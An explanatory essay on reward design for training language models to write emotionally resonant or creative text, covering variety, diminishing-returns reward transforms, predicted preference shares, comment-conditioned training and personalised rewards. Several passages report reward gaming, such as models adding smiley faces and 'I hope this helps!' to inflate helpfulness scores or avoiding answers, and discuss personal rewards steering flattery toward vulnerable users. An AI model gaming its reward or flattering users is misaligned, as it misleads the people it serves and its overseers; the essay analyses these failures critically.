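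If each poem is rewarded without regard to the others, no choice of rewards can represent a preference for variety. Suppose a reader wants two poems, one funny and one sad, in either order. For "sad, then funny" to beat "sad, then sad", a funny second poem must have a higher reward than a sad one. But for "funny, then sad" to beat "funny, then funny", it must have a lower reward, which contradicts the first requirement. An example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) has the same structure. The paper proved that some tasks can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

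A single number can still represent variety if it is the score for a whole set of poems. The policy, or the reward model, then needs a record of what the reader has already seen. Rating also takes more work, because a rater has to read ten poems to produce one score, and that score doesn't show which poem was repetitive.

Models trained on per-text rewards fall into repetition, as the stock phrases in *RLVER* showed. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models added smiley faces and "I hope this helps!" to raise their helpfulness scores. Such a phrase may please a reader once, but it raises the reward every time. According to Fein and colleagues, Chung and colleagues noted in 2025 that a robust reward for creative writing is hard to learn because so many different texts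 can be good.

### Several rewards with diminishing returns

A developer can keep separate rewards for qualities such as comfort and accuracy, but adding them up allows a very high score to hide a very low one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues address this by transforming a reward before adding it to the others. Their method borrows from economic models in which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. With the settings they chose, a reward r becomes

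- ln(r + 1) if r is above 0
- 2r if r is 0 or below

Gains above the threshold of 0 therefore count for less and less, while losses below it count double. Suppose a developer applies this to accuracy but not to comfort:

| | Accuracy | Comfort | Plain sum | Sum after transforming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | −3 | 7 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Letter B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.1 |

Letter A is very comforting and badly wrong. The plain sum treats the letters as equal, but the transformed one clearly favours B.

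Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model and separate rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, transforming only the harmlessness reward. A language model then compared the new model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, it judged the new model more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so with ties included, the new model won about 34% and lost 11%.

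The results depended heavily on the settings. When the researchers kept the logarithm but removed the double penalty, the model's win rate for helpfulness fell to 7% because it often avoided answering.

The threshold is also a problem because the researchers' reward models learned from comparisons and so have no fixed zero point. Adding 3 to every accuracy reward wouldn't affect ordinary training, but after the transformation it gives letter A a total of 7 and letter B 3.8, so letter A scores higher despite being inaccurate. The transformed rewards are still added together, so training still can't distinguish between letters with the same total but different individual rewards.

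### Predicting how people split

A model can predict what share of people would prefer each text, instead of predicting a winner. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this for pairs of replies. They used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and 50,000 prompts with one label each, so both kinds of data had about the same total number of labels.

With only one label per prompt, the model never sees the share it is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore rewarded a prediction p with

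1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the labeller preferred the second reply and 0 otherwise. The highest average reward comes from predicting the true share. If 80% of people prefer the second reply, a prediction of 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, while a prediction of 1 earns 0.80. Exaggerated confidence therefore costs the model something even when it picks the more popular reply.

This worked better than training on the prompts with ten labels, probably because the training covered a wider range of prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, the typical error in the predicted share fell to about 28 percentage points, compared with 33 for the best method without extra training. Simply rescaling the original model's confidence gave an error of 29. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulating randomly chosen personas, so the predictions describe disagreement among simulated people.

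A developer who sees a prediction of 50% knows that the pair is contentious and could ask the user what they want or collect more ratings. But if the system has to send one text without asking, it needs a cut-off, and a 51% share produces the same decision as a 99% share.

### Training on comments

Readers can explain their reactions in words, and some methods train models directly on those explanations. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from keeping whole critiques to reducing each judgement to one number.

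Luo and colleagues use a method at the first end of this range, which they call a *feedback-conditional policy*:

1. The model writes replies to many prompts, and a critic comments on each one.
2. The model trains on these examples with the comment placed before the prompt, so it learns which replies tend to receive which comments.
3. To get a good reply, the user puts a desired comment, such as "clear and correct", before a new prompt.
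4. In further rounds, the model writes replies for desired comments, receives new comments on them and trains on the results.

In the ideal case, the chance of writing reply y for the desired comment c is proportional to

ρ(y) × P(c | y)

where ρ(y) is the starting model's chance of writing y, and P(c | y) is the chance that y would receive the comment. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write P, Q and R, and the texts have these chances of receiving two comments:

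| | P (elegy) | Q (cheerful note) | R (notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cried, and I'm glad I read it" | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| "That cheered me up" | 2% | 40% | 5% |

Users who ask for the first comment get the elegy 91% of the time, and users who ask for the second get the cheerful note 85% of the time. The model can learn from both reactions without anyone deciding which is worth more.

Each comment still defines a single reward. Luo and colleagues show that the ideal policy maximises the logarithm of P(c | y) minus the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the usual objective with β set to 1. A user can therefore choose among many rewards when generating text, but the chosen comment ranks the texts along one scale.

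In a test on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on numerical scores from the same critic. The desired comment clearly influenced the model, which got 68.5% of one set of problems right when the comment was positive and 17.1% when it was negative.

The similar accuracy shows that the method can work, but not that comments are better than numerical scores. The method still relied on scores, because the researchers used those given by the critic, GPT-5-nano, to select the positive comments. Comments in the style of ordinary users produced less accurate models than comments in the style of professional reviewers (32.8% against 35.3%). When the researchers asked for concise replies, short replies earned approving comments, which made later replies even shorter until training became unstable.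 The researchers had to remove comments about length. None of their tests involved emotional or creative writing.

Written reasons can also mislead. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. When Fein and colleagues trained models to explain their verdicts on stories, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72%. GPT-4.1 had only the texts to work from, whereas a reader's own account of why a story hurt would contain information that isn't in the story.

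### Fitting the reward to one reader

If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, a system that can't distinguish between users has no good option. It can disappoint 49% of them every time, or choose at random and disappoint everyone about half the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for personal rewards. In their method, the reward for person h is a weighted sum:

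reward = w₁ · feature₁ + w₂ · feature₂ + …

Each reader has their own weights for the text's features, which are the same for everyone. Suppose the features are frankness and cheer. Text P scores 0.9 on frankness and 0.1 on cheer, and text Q scores 0.1 and 0.9. For a reader with weights of 2 and −1, P gets a reward of 1.7 and Q gets −0.7. For a reader with weights of −1 and 1, P gets −0.8 and Q gets 0.8.

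The reward model learns the features from many raters' comparisons, so nobody has to name them, but the data must record which rater made each choice. For a new person, developers keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to compare an ordinary reward model with a personal one that adapts to each rater. When raters had opposing tastes, the ordinary model did no better than chance because their choices cancelled out. The personal model could still predict new raters' choices after seeing a few of their comparisons. When the original raters mostly agreed, adapting the model did little for two of the three new raters.

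In another test, each model chose the best of up to 40 replies. After 30 comparisons from one new rater, the personal model's choice was better by that rater's standards 66% of the time, excluding ties. But the tastes in this test concerned length, adjectives, alliteration and words repeated from the prompt, all of which a computer can count exactly, unlike consolation. If a reader cares about a quality that mattered to none of the original raters, there may also be no combination of the learned features that fits.

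Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, personalise the policy itself. For stories, they trained 16 versions of a small language model, each to do well on a different measure of quality. They then used a person's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each measure. These estimates serve as weights for averaging the versions' parameters into one model, so a new user needs no further training run. The weights start equal and shift as the person makes more comparisons, much like shrinkage for raters' slopes.

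Language models simulated the users and judged the results. The table shows how often they preferred the merged model's stories to each alternative's, excluding ties.

| Alternative | 100 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| Weights that best fit the comparisons, with no pull towards equality | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| A related method that allows negative weights | 33.2% | 33.7% |
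| Equal weights plus a written summary of the user's taste | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| Separate fine-tuning for each user | 36.1% | 49.0% |

The method clearly beat equal weights, but with 100 comparisons it lost to every other alternative in the table. Removing the pull towards equal weights made the estimates less stable, but the simulated users liked the resulting stories more. The result for negative weights may reflect a limitation of the main method, which can ignore a quality that a user dislikes but can't steer away from it. The two methods also merge models differently, which may explain part of the gap.

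The written summary did surprisingly well. To produce it, a language model inferred the user's principles from the same comparisons and put them in the prompt. Because these principles were in words, a user could read and correct them.

### Objections to personal rewards

Every personal method needs data from the person it serves. Shen and colleagues found some benefit after only 10 comparisons, but their users were simulated, so they didn't get tired or change their tastes with their mood. A bereaved reader might have to read 200 elegies to make 100 comparisons. The answers would also reflect the reader's taste in the week they were given, and someone who wants consolation in March may want a more challenging poem by June.

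Privacy is a second concern. A reward fitted to someone's feelings is a record of what comforts, frightens and angers them. An advertiser or an abusive partner could use it to write messages that are hard for that person to resist. Barreto and colleagues note that each person's weights can be learned locally, separately from the shared features. A company might then never need to collect the weights, although anyone with access to the person's device might still read them.

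Personal rewards can also direct flattery at the people most susceptible to it. Suppose every user gives an honest reply 0.7, while 80% of users give a flattering reply 0.5 and the other 20% give it 0.9. The flattering reply averages 0.58, so a pooled reward favours the honest reply for everyone. With personal rewards, the 20% who enjoy flattery get it. They may include people who are lonely or unsure of themselves, and their continued approval would look like evidence that the system understands them.

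A personal reward would at least spare users who dislike flattery, even if most people like it. Barreto and colleagues suggest limiting the features or the weights so that a model stays within common ethical norms and scientific consensus whatever a user prefers. For example, a developer could keep every user's weight on agreement with false beliefs at or below zero. But features learned from comparisons have no labels, so the developer would first have to find out which of them, if any, measures that kind of agreement.
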